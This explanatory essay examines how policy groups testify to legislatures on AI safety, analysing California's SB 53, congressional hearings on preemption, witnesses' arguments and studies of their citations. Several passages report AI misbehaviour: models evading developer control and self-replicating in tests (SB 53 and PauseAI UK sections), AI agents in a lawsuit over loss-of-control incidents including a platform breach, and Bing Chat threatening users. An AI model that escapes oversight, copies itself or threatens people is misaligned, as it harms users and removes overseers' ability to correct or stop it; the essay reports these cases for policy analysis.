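# How policy organisations testify to legislatures on AI safety

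## What is legislative testimony on AI safety, and who gives it?

Legislative testimony on AI safety is the evidence that people outside a legislature give to its committees about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually with a recommendation about what the law should require. It may be a short speech at a hearing, a long written statement, a letter for or against a bill, or a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. Companies, unions, academics and trade associations testify, as do policy organisations, which are think tanks and advocacy groups that try to inform or change public policy.

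Lawmakers occasionally credit this evidence in the law itself. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was one of the first American laws on the most powerful AI models. One of its opening findings cites testimony from legislative hearings as evidence of the advances in AI that the law addresses. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, holds a copy of the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill is unusually well documented, and its records contain much of the vocabulary of the wider debate.

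### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53 uses computation as a stand-in for capability and defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A developer is a company that trains such models. The law applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

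Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage from a frontier model. Each law sets its own threshold. SB 53 sets it at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. As late as July 2025, the bill set the threshold at 100 people rather than 50, according to the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

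A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Several companies wrote one before any law required it. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts its models into safety levels. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that are not yet of practical use to an attacker. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but leaves most of the content to them, and much of the testimony is about whether that is good enough.

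The last term is preemption, the displacement of a lower law by a higher one. Adkins and Pepper (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, that a federal statute can override state law expressly or by implication from its structure and purpose. The AI dispute is mostly about express preemption. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States also preempt local law, as California does in SB 53, which stops its cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

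### How a bill moves, and where outsiders come in

Once a bill is drafted, a legislator introduces it, a committee hears witnesses, members amend it and vote, and then the full chamber votes. In a two-chamber legislature, the other house then follows much the same steps before the bill reaches a governor or president. Congress separates the hearing from the "markup", the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. For instance, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026) announced two subcommittee hearings and one full committee markup for one week in June. A Californian committee normally hears witnesses and votes in one sitting.

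SB 53 took a slightly longer route than most bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. The Assembly's privacy committee heard and approved it on 16 July. In early September, Wiener accepted substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. Assembly rules then required the bill to return to the committee, which passed it again on 11 September, 12 to 1. At the July hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had had about a week to digest the material, which included a 53-page staff analysis (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

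Outsiders can help shape a bill as early as the drafting stage. In California, an organisation can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it formally backs the bill and helps the legislator develop it. SB 53's three sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In Congress and most other places, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it.

Private briefings can happen at any stage. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said in June 2026 that his committee had held round tables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI laboratories (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Unlike hearings, private briefings usually leave no public record, so anyone who counts only hearings will underestimate how much contact legislators have with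 people who want to persuade them.

Oral testimony to Congress is by invitation. Witnesses have no inherent right to appear (Davis, *House Committee Hearings*, 2007). They must generally file a written statement, often 24 to 48 hours before the hearing. Staff may use that time to outline the statement, draft questions for each witness and copy the text for the press, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). At the hearing, witnesses only summarise the statement, so the full argument is in the written version. Every committee member may then question each witness for five minutes. An organisation without an invitation can still send a letter, which the committee may print in the hearing record.

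California gives witnesses even less time. The privacy committee allowed two witnesses on each side of SB 53, with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode argued for the safety provisions. The other supporting witness, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, spent her time on a plan for a public computing cluster, and the bill's third sponsor spoke only one sentence.

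Most organisations make their case in a position letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* page sets the usual deadline for inclusion in the staff analysis, which members read, at noon one week before the hearing. The deadline for the legislator's own amendments falls only four days earlier. In *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for that bill's September hearing, the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions since the latest changes.

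That analysis has 56 entries in support, but three are variants of Encode's name. The staff reprinted one supporting letter, from Anthropic, and one joint letter from three business groups that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. They listed everyone else only by name. Committees also record positions differently. The privacy committee lists "oppose unless amended" under its own heading, whereas the California Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee records it as plain opposition and refuses "support if amended" letters, according to its *Letter Policy*.

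The letters are public records, but CalMatters (2026) found that the legislature did not post them online, so people had to request them from staff bill by bill. Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters that some committee consultants slanted their analyses. In February 2026, two Assembly members introduced bills to have the letters published.

A British select committee works differently because it usually examines a topic rather than a bill. It publishes a call for evidence, and anyone may answer. Members often choose their oral witnesses after reading the written submissions, so a good submission can lead to an invitation to testify. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a submission should be short, be original and set out what the writer wants the government to do. The committee publishes most of what it receives and normally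 ends with a report. It cannot require anyone to act on the report, though it expects the government to respond within two months.

Testimony to a legislature is legally different from a public comment to an agency, although the Californian privacy committee's website calls written testimony "public comment". An agency makes rules under an existing law. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court may strike down the rule if it fails to. A legislature does not have to respond to its witnesses. The same organisations often testify first and comment later. SB 53, for example, directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and to take account of input from academics, industry and others.

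### Who testifies

The policy organisations in this field want different things, and it helps to sort them that way.

AI safety groups worry most about catastrophic risk and want legal duties on developers. Encode AI, a youth-led group from California, told legislators that SB 53 would hold companies to promises they had already made. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in Washington, presses Congress for safeguards and has opposed attempts to suspend state AI laws. ControlAI, which began in London, goes further than the other three and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

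Market-oriented think tanks fear that early or conflicting rules will hold AI back. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws to give innovators "breathing space". The Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, also favours light regulation. Such groups do not necessarily reject all legislation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a Congress eager to regulate and a president likely to veto heavy rules could still agree on a light-touch law.

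Other groups focus on present harms and corporate power. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry has already fooled the public once, and that workers and children need protection from it now. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, works on surveillance and how police and governments use technology. These groups can take the same position as the safety groups on particular votes for their own reasons, as when both opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

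Research institutes mainly offer expertise but also make recommendations. The Institute for Law and AI studies the legal questions that advanced AI raises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) approaches AI through national security and trade, and the Federation of American Scientists through science policy.

Trade associations form a separate class because they speak for member companies. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software firms, is probably the "Business Software Association" listed among SB 53's opponents. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the July hearing that she was still discussing the bill's implications with her members, which is how a trade association arrives at a position. An association can also oppose a bill so that a member company does not have to do so under its own name. When the committee's vice chair asked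 in September why the large platforms had taken no position on SB 53, Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. Several associations had just testified against the bill as it stood. The same bodies are active in Washington, where the Computer & Communications Industry Association was arguing for a single national rulebook in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

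Some organisations are hard to place in either class. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that works on AI safety research, and its director, Chris Meserole, told Ogles's subcommittee that he had not come to advocate particular policies. Its work resembles that of a research institute, but its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes it resemble a trade association. Companies also do not always side with their industry. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53. Some think tanks take money from companies with a stake in the outcome.

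Two hearings of the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade show the mix of witnesses. The witnesses appear in Hendrix's (2025) transcript, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*, and on the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' (2026) page, *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"*.

| Hearing | Witness | Organisation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
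| 21 May 2025 | Amba Kak | AI Now Institute | Present harms and corporate power |
| 21 May 2025 | Adam Thierer | R Street Institute | Market-oriented think tank |
| 21 May 2025 | Sean Heather | US Chamber of Commerce | Business association |
| 21 May 2025 | Marc Bhargava | General Catalyst | Investment firm |
| 30 June 2026 | Neil Chilson | Abundance Institute | Market-oriented think tank |
| 30 June 2026 | Jason Fiorillo | Boston Dynamics | Robotics company |
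| 30 June 2026 | Marty Durbin | US Chamber of Commerce | Business association |
| 30 June 2026 | Jedidah Isler | Federation of American Scientists | Research institute |

The first hearing came a week after the full committee's Republicans approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Thierer and Heather supported a moratorium, Bhargava preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies, and only Kak spoke against the moratorium. The second hearing covered ten bills, six of them still unnumbered drafts, on subjects from robotics to memory chips, so its witnesses had much to discuss besides AI.

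Policy organisations held four of the eight seats, and no AI safety group held any. One subcommittee that deals with commerce is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. In Sacramento, by contrast, Wiener brought his own supporting witnesses, and in September both came from organisations that had sponsored his bill.

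## How does an organisation turn evidence into a recommendation?

In most testimony on AI, the witness states a fact, gives a source for it, infers what will happen if the law changes or stays as it is, and asks the legislature for something. Footnotes can support the fact but seldom support the inference, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Four documents from organisations with very different aims show how the steps fit together. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) urged a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025 to override many state AI laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had asked a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee for nearly the opposite on 21 May. Her spoken statement is in the official hearing record, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). In August 2025, Encode (2025) and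 its allies wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee, to support SB 53. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent written evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer systems behind essential services.

Each document contains several arguments. The table follows one from each.

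| Document | Fact | Source given | Inference | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | More than 1,000 AI bills are pending in the states | An article he co-wrote | Companies will face conflicting rules, and one or two large states will set policy for everyone | Congress should override state rules on frontier models |
| Kak | Chatbots, voice-cloning scams and automated benefit decisions have already hurt people | Individual cases, described aloud | The harms will spread, and some can never be put right | Congress should reject a moratorium on state AI laws |
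| Encode | Developers manage severe risks with no duty to tell the public how | A state-commissioned expert report and the companies' own commitments | Disclosure will produce evidence about the risks at little cost | The committee should pass SB 53 |
| PauseAI UK | AI models' success rate in self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025 | The government's AI Security Institute | AI systems inside essential services may become hard to switch off | Operators should have to maintain a means of shutdown and a fallback |

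### Which harms count as known

Thierer treats the damage done by regulation as established and the damage done by AI as mostly hypothetical. He writes that the evidence shows European rules "devastated the European digital economy", and cites two Wall Street Journal articles. He refers to harms that "might" come from AI applications and says that existing law can deal with them. To support this, he quotes a statement from the Massachusetts attorney general's office that current consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. The statement shows that these laws apply, but not that they are sufficient to deal with the harms.

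Kak had already answered this argument in May, when she told the subcommittee that companies would not be releasing so many products that exploit children if general rules were enough. As examples of known harms, she described a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot, and a Texas grandmother whom scammers called using a copy of her grandson's voice. She also cited older systems that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She doubted the benefits, and said "the receipts don't exist yet" when a congressman asked about AI curing cancer.

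Her older cases are strong evidence that automated decisions can hurt thousands of people at once, but weaker evidence about the companies she was criticising, because both cases involved public benefits programmes rather than chatbots from large technology firms. She did not discuss catastrophic risk.

Encode takes a third position. It concedes that the severe harms are unproven and treats this as a reason to legislate. It relies on an expert report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which describes the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing". Encode treats as certain that companies have no duty to publish their safety practices or report serious incidents. On this view, SB 53 would help to gather the missing evidence, so the lack of proof is not a reason to oppose it.

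The letter is less cautious elsewhere. Encode tells the committee that the benefits of avoiding catastrophe greatly outweigh the bill's cost, but it estimates neither the cost nor the chance of a catastrophe. It makes this claim because an appropriations committee looks at spending. For the same reason, Encode points out that the bill's public computing cluster would cost nothing until the legislature funded it, and that a civil penalty would more than pay for enforcement. The penalty would do so only if the state brought a case and won.

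PauseAI UK treats ordinary computer failures as the known harm. It cites the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which delayed more than 11,000 appointments and, according to a government statement, contributed to a patient's death. It is more tentative about AI. It says shutdown "may" become harder as systems act more independently, and a system that can copy itself "may not" have a single point at which someone can stop it. The self-replication figures are evidence of what models can do in evaluations, but they do not show that any system inside a power grid or hospital has copied itself.

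### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is incomplete, a recommendation depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Thierer puts it on the regulator. He complains that European law treats entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent, asks for strict cost-benefit analysis of federal rules, and wants states to consider milder measures such as training before they regulate. He does not hold his own proposal to this standard. He asserts that the costs of state rules for frontier models would outweigh any local benefits. His footnotes cite a researcher's estimates of what AI laws might cost, but he gives no figure in the statement and does not estimate the benefits that Congress would remove.

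Kak argues that companies should have to show that their systems work as claimed, and that some products should never reach the market. Her reason is that some harms, such as a child's death, are irreversible, so a lawsuit comes too late. This is persuasive for the gravest cases but less so for a wrong decision about unemployment benefit, which an official can correct, although Kak would reply that such remedies are slow and expensive.

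Encode tries to reduce the need for proof by arguing that SB 53 would impose very little burden. It says the bill would require little more of the largest companies than they already do voluntarily, and would not affect smaller ones. An opponent might then ask what the law would add. Encode's answer is that the largest developers would be legally required to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents.

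PauseAI UK takes the unusual approach of asking for ministers to justify a decision not to act. One proposed amendment would give the Secretary of State 12 months to consider a code of practice for AI in essential services. The minister could refuse to issue one but would have to publish the reasons. Another would require a regular report on whether the law should extend to public authorities and, if not, why existing measures were sufficient. Such requests are easy for a legislature to grant because they don't commit the government to any particular rule. They also give campaigners a written explanation to challenge later.

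Operators would have to test their means of shutdown periodically and report the results to a regulator. Under PauseAI UK's guidance, they would also report an AI failure if they were unsure whether it was of a new kind.

### Arguing from history

Thierer's main analogy is the American internet of the 1990s. He says that Congress let digital technology be "born free" and kept the states from overregulating it, and that American companies then led the world. He cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, and wants Congress to "work the same magic" for AI.

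Another witness at the September hearing, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St Louis, used the same period to argue the opposite. According to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he said that states had filled the gap Congress left by writing laws on data breaches, privacy and data security, and that these laws made people willing to give Amazon their credit card numbers. Kak drew on a later period, the decade in which Congress failed to regulate social media. We cannot tell from this history which of the three witnesses is right, because federal restraint, state laws and commercial success all happened together.

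Under questioning, Thierer offered a second analogy, saying that nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration, or 50 aviation regulators making planes change at every state border. The analogy supports having one regulator, but it is a poor argument for having few rules, because the federal agencies he named can keep a drug off the market or a plane on the ground. His own plan for frontier models is much lighter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee safety, and Congress "can" give them more authority and money.

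PauseAI UK handles its analogy more carefully. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. PauseAI UK says that the incident had nothing to do with AI, and explains how an AI failure might differ. For example, engineers could trace the CrowdStrike fault through the code, whereas a machine-learning system has no explicit logic to trace. Both cases involve the danger of depending on a system with no fallback. The organisation argues for preparing in advance, just as a fire exit should be cleared before a fire. The comparison supports the request for a fallback well, but it doesn't support the separate worry that AI systems will become technically hard to shut down, which has to rest on the test results.

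Encode's letter relies on the authority of the California report and hardly uses history. Governor Newsom, who would have to sign or veto SB 53, had set up the expert group behind the report. Encode matches four of the report's recommendations to provisions of the bill, quoting the report each time. It admits that the report endorses no specific legislation, but a reader could easily think that the bill simply writes the report into law.

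### How exact the request is

Kak asked Congress to reject the moratorium and to treat the states' transparency laws as "the floor, not the ceiling". In response to members' questions, she also called for bans on the worst practices, disclosure by the companies that build models as well as those that use them, limits on data collection, and reports on the power and water that data centres consume. She put none of this in a form that a committee could vote on. That mattered little in May, when the immediate choice was for or against the moratorium, but anyone drafting a federal law would have had most of the work left to do.

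Thierer asked Congress to preempt state AI rules and described the limits of that preemption. He still thought a moratorium was possible, but if Congress preferred permanent preemption, he wanted it first to displace state rules on frontier models and the laboratories that build them. He also wanted it to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments meant to prevent discrimination by AI. States would keep their general laws and their control over matters such as policing, schools and elections. A standing federal working group would try to resolve the remaining disputes with them. He did not draft a clause, but his footnotes quote the wording Congress used to limit state rules on telecommunications, airlines, railways and medical devices, so committee staff could have started from that.

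Encode's request was specific because the bill already existed. The 34 people who signed the letter for their organisations asked for support for the bill's 17 July version and cited one of its requirements by subsection. The first three signatories represented the bill's sponsors.

PauseAI UK went furthest, supplying wording for six parts of the bill and, for the most detailed amendments, the page and line at which to insert it. A member of the committee could have proposed the text almost unchanged. PauseAI UK also offered fallback positions. If the committee thought the shutdown duty went too far, it could instead ask the government to publish guidance within 12 months and to make regulations if the guidance proved inadequate. PauseAI UK did not ask for the pause in AI development from which it takes its name, which would not have suited a bill on the resilience of essential services.

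Exact wording also lets a reader check whether a proposed clause fits the argument for it. PauseAI UK complains that regulators cannot see patterns in AI failures because the present criteria do not identify them, so the same fault may return elsewhere. Yet its new factor for judging whether an incident is significant is whether the failure is of a kind "not previously observed in the relevant sector". A pattern consists of repeats, but the second and third cases of the same fault would not count under this factor. Repeats that disrupted enough people would still reach the regulator, and a companion amendment would then make the operator describe the AI system involved, but minor repeats could go unreported. Kak's requests are too general to check in this way.

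### One claim, traced to its source

Thierer's case for urgency depends on his statement that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were "already pending". His footnote cites "1,000 AI Bills: Time for Congress to Get Serious About Preemption", an article published on 9 May 2025 in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Thierer wrote it with Kevin Frazier, another of the four witnesses at the September hearing.

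An article from May cannot show what was pending in September, because a bill stops being pending once it passes or fails, and most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by midsummer. The article does support Thierer's earlier, more accurate wording. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told the May hearing that state and other lawmakers had "introduced" over 1,000 bills in less than five months.

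The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on developers. Most bills never become law, and Kak told the May hearing that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), though she gave no source for that figure in her spoken statement. If she was roughly right, many of the 1,000 bills had little to do with how companies train frontier models, which is where Thierer most wanted Congress to act.

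Repetition made the figure sound firmer than it was. Two Republican members used it in May, and one of them, Jay Obernolte, gave it as the reason the moratorium was urgent. In September the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, mentioned about a thousand pieces of legislation in his opening remarks. Thierer then introduced his own figure by saying "As you noted, Mr. Chair", and listeners might have taken the two figures for independent counts.

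The other three organisations also overstate their evidence, though less, and each overstatement supports their request. Encode writes that the California report "recommends" stronger protection for whistleblowers, but the passage it quotes says only that policymakers "may consider" broader protections. PauseAI UK writes in its summary that "relevant capabilities" are doubling roughly every eight months, but its fuller quotation from the AI Security Institute is about one measure, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided. Kak stated as fact that a chatbot had led the Florida teenager to kill himself, but an Associated Press headline in the hearing record attributes that account to a lawsuit.

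### What questioning adds

Encode sent its committee a letter and PauseAI UK sent its committee a written submission, so no one could interrupt their arguments. At the House hearings, members could question witnesses about weak points, and a few did.

The best example comes from September, after Richards had told the subcommittee that federal preemption of state laws touching AI would be reckless. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, understood Richards to oppose all preemption and tested that position with a hypothetical. One state requires no testing of a new model, another requires tests in 27 specific areas, and a third requires tests in 35. Lieu asked how a company with a single model could comply if 17 states were regulating it.

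Richards conceded that this would be "very challenging", but said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal AI law, which would naturally displace some state rules. His opening statement had suggested a much broader objection. Minutes earlier, Lieu had reminded Thierer that the moratorium had failed and asked what Congress should regulate instead. Thierer replied that federal legislation could borrow ideas from California and New York, though he named no specific duty for developers. The two witnesses had begun far apart, but after Lieu's questions both accepted that a federal law might replace some state rules. They still differed on how many it should replace and what should replace them. The transcript records no vote or amendment as a result.

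Richards may have conceded more than he needed to. A company could run all the required tests and satisfy every state unless the tests contradicted each other. The strictest states would then set the rule for the whole country, but that is a separate objection, which Thierer also makes. Lieu did not distinguish between conflicting rules and cumulative ones in his example, and Richards did not raise the point.

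Friendly questions can also expose gaps in the evidence. In May, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI law, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. He then admitted that he knew of no good data on the cost of Colorado's law, which was not yet in force. An important part of the case against state laws was therefore still a forecast.

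Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tested the claim that regulation had ruined Europe's technology industry. She asked Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, how immigration, research funding and bankruptcy law affect innovation. Bhargava still blamed European rules for some of the damage, but he agreed that many factors had held Europe back, "not solely regulation". Thierer, who was on the same panel, still blamed regulation alone in his written statement to the Judiciary subcommittee four months later.

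Many claims are not examined this way. Thierer told the May hearing, quoting the Wall Street Journal, that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. Representative Russell Fry later mentioned that the figure came from a survey cited in the article. Nobody asked who had run the survey or what it counted as compliance. Several members spent most of their five minutes giving speeches.

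The Judiciary subcommittee also put its witnesses under oath, which made at least one of them more careful. When Lieu asked about SB 53, Richards said he had not studied it closely enough to answer questions under oath. Members can send written questions after a hearing, and the committee prints the replies. Issa sent some to the other three witnesses in September, but the record lists none for Richards.

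## What evidence do organisations cite, and how strong is it?

Committee members rarely look up a witness's footnotes during a hearing, so it matters a good deal which sources organisations choose to cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources in 2,664 public comments on AI policy submitted to federal agencies. These comments were not testimony to legislatures, but many of the same kinds of organisation write both.

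### What commenters cite

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from 208 results. Dockets are public files on proposed rules or requests for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The table for one of the paper's regressions lists only 26 dockets. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments and dropped the 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80% of which came from individuals. They then removed duplicates, supplementary attachments and files without usable text.

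Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extracted the citations from hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. When the team checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand, the model had found about 82% of the links and 81% of the footnotes and references. About a fifth of its results in those categories did not match the hand-marked version. Errors of that size should not distort comparisons between groups unless the model was less accurate on some groups' comments than on others'.

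The final count was 26,540 citations. More than half were to websites, a category that includes news stories, company blogs and technical reports. Research articles made up a fifth, government documents slightly less, and legal sources 6%.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression that holds length constant. It predicts the number of citations from the type of commenter and the logarithm of the word count, and it allows for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations. A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A business comment of typical length has about four, and the other groups compare with it as follows.

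| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

A civil society comment of typical length has about nine citations. Civil society groups cite research articles at more than three times the rate of businesses, and universities cite them at about eight times the business rate.

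The gap between civil society groups and trade associations is not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Trade associations, which speak for companies, cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and the paper suggests that firms leave the formal argument to their associations. Comparing only companies with campaigners therefore underestimates the evidence that industry submits.

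### Preprints and self-citation

A preprint is a research paper posted before peer review. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when cited. The share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations to 51.0% among civil society groups, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant after adjustment for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. The citations covered 921 different preprints, of which 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the others were probably too recent to have done so.

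AI researchers normally post papers before peer review, so a witness who waited for peer-reviewed versions would often be describing older models. Citing preprints is therefore reasonable, but legislative staff must then judge the methods themselves. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a measure of quality, and their paper is also a preprint.

In the self-citation analysis, 55.8% of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. The analysis found no reliable difference between types of commenter, contrary to the hypothesis that businesses would cite themselves most, as earlier research had found with the food industry. Just 38 commenters made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

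An organisation can have good reason to cite its own work, for instance when it has done the only research on a question. But readers may mistake thekind of footnote this produces for outside confirmation, as could easily happen when Thierer cites his own article on the 1,000 bills.

The paper's own table shows that universities cite their own research far more often than businesses do, in 40.3% of the works they cite against 15.6%. The paper's discussion is therefore wrong to say that business commenters do so most often. Preprints made up 64.1% of the research that businesses cited from their own organisations, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups, but this comparison involves only 117 business self-citations and the paper describes it as exploratory. The paper's method also detects self-citation better in research articles than on websites, so it may miss much of what organisations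 cite from their own web pages.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers. Issue advocates present evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they back, while honest brokers present evidence from different points of view, which leaves policymakers with more options. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates because they cite relatively little and rely mostly on websites, and civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite more of every kind of source.

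This is the least convincing part of the paper, because an organisation can cite a wide range of sources and still argue for one policy. Encode's letter and Thierer's statement are both advocacy in Pielke's sense, however good their sources. The paper acknowledges that it measured only a comment's capacity to broaden or narrow the debate and did not examine what each citation was for. It also notes that self-citation varies more between individual organisations than between sectors, which suggests that the labels fit organisations better than whole groups.

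The civil society category is also very broad, and probably includes both AI safety groups and market-oriented think tanks that want the opposite laws. The software that sorted organisations by industry was right 84% of the time on a test sample of 100.

Some of the findings may not carry over to legislatures. Commenters have more reason than witnesses to build a documented record, because agencies often ask detailed technical questions and, unlike legislatures, may have to respond to comments. The two-page minimum would also have excluded most oral statements and any one-page position letter. The citation counts do not measure whether a source is sound or relevant, or whether the comment changed the rule.

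### What each party reads

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) studied 49,345 documents from congressional committees, including hearing transcripts and witness statements, and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Only 5 to 6% of the scientific papers that these documents cited were cited by both sides of the partisan divide.

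The figure exaggerates the divide a little, because a paper cited only once cannot be shared by both parties. In the study, shuffling the citations at random, while keeping the totals for each party and each paper, gave the overlap expected by chance, which was 12 to 13%. Among papers cited at least twice, the overlap was 31.1% in Congress, against an expected 58.7%, and 20.5% for think tanks, against an expected 50.6%.

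The gap exists partly because the parties work on different subjects, but it persists when they work on the same one. The paper compares two reports on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. Together the reports cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. The Urban Institute report cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the other report cited research almost exclusively on jobs. Each report could be accurate and still leave out much of what a legislator needs to know.

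Publications from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones, and documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely as those from Republican-controlled committees.

In the follow-up *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that computer science papers are especially unlikely to be cited by both sides. This happens at only 20 to 25% of the rate that chance predicts, compared with about half in economics. The congressional records end with the 2019–2020 Congress, before most testimony on frontier models. Hearings are also classified by the party in control, so a statement from the minority's witness counts towards the majority. The joint draft from Obernolte and Trahan suggests, too, that AI safety does not divide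 neatly by party. The results are still a good reason for a committee to hear from more than one organisation, even if the first one's footnotes are accurate.

### The evidence that AI is dangerous

Evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks from future capabilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Organisations that testify about catastrophic risk therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

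Real incidents are the most direct kind of evidence. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the allegations hold up, they will show that AI agents can become hard to control outside the laboratory. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls an AI system and there is no clear way to regain control, and in February it judged that current systems were not capable of this. The incidents in the lawsuit presumably fall well short of that definition, so a witness who cited "80 loss-of-control incidents" without explaining the term would make them sound like near-catastrophes.

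A count of incidents also does not show how common they are unless we know how often people used the systems without trouble, and it includes only the cases that became known. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it.

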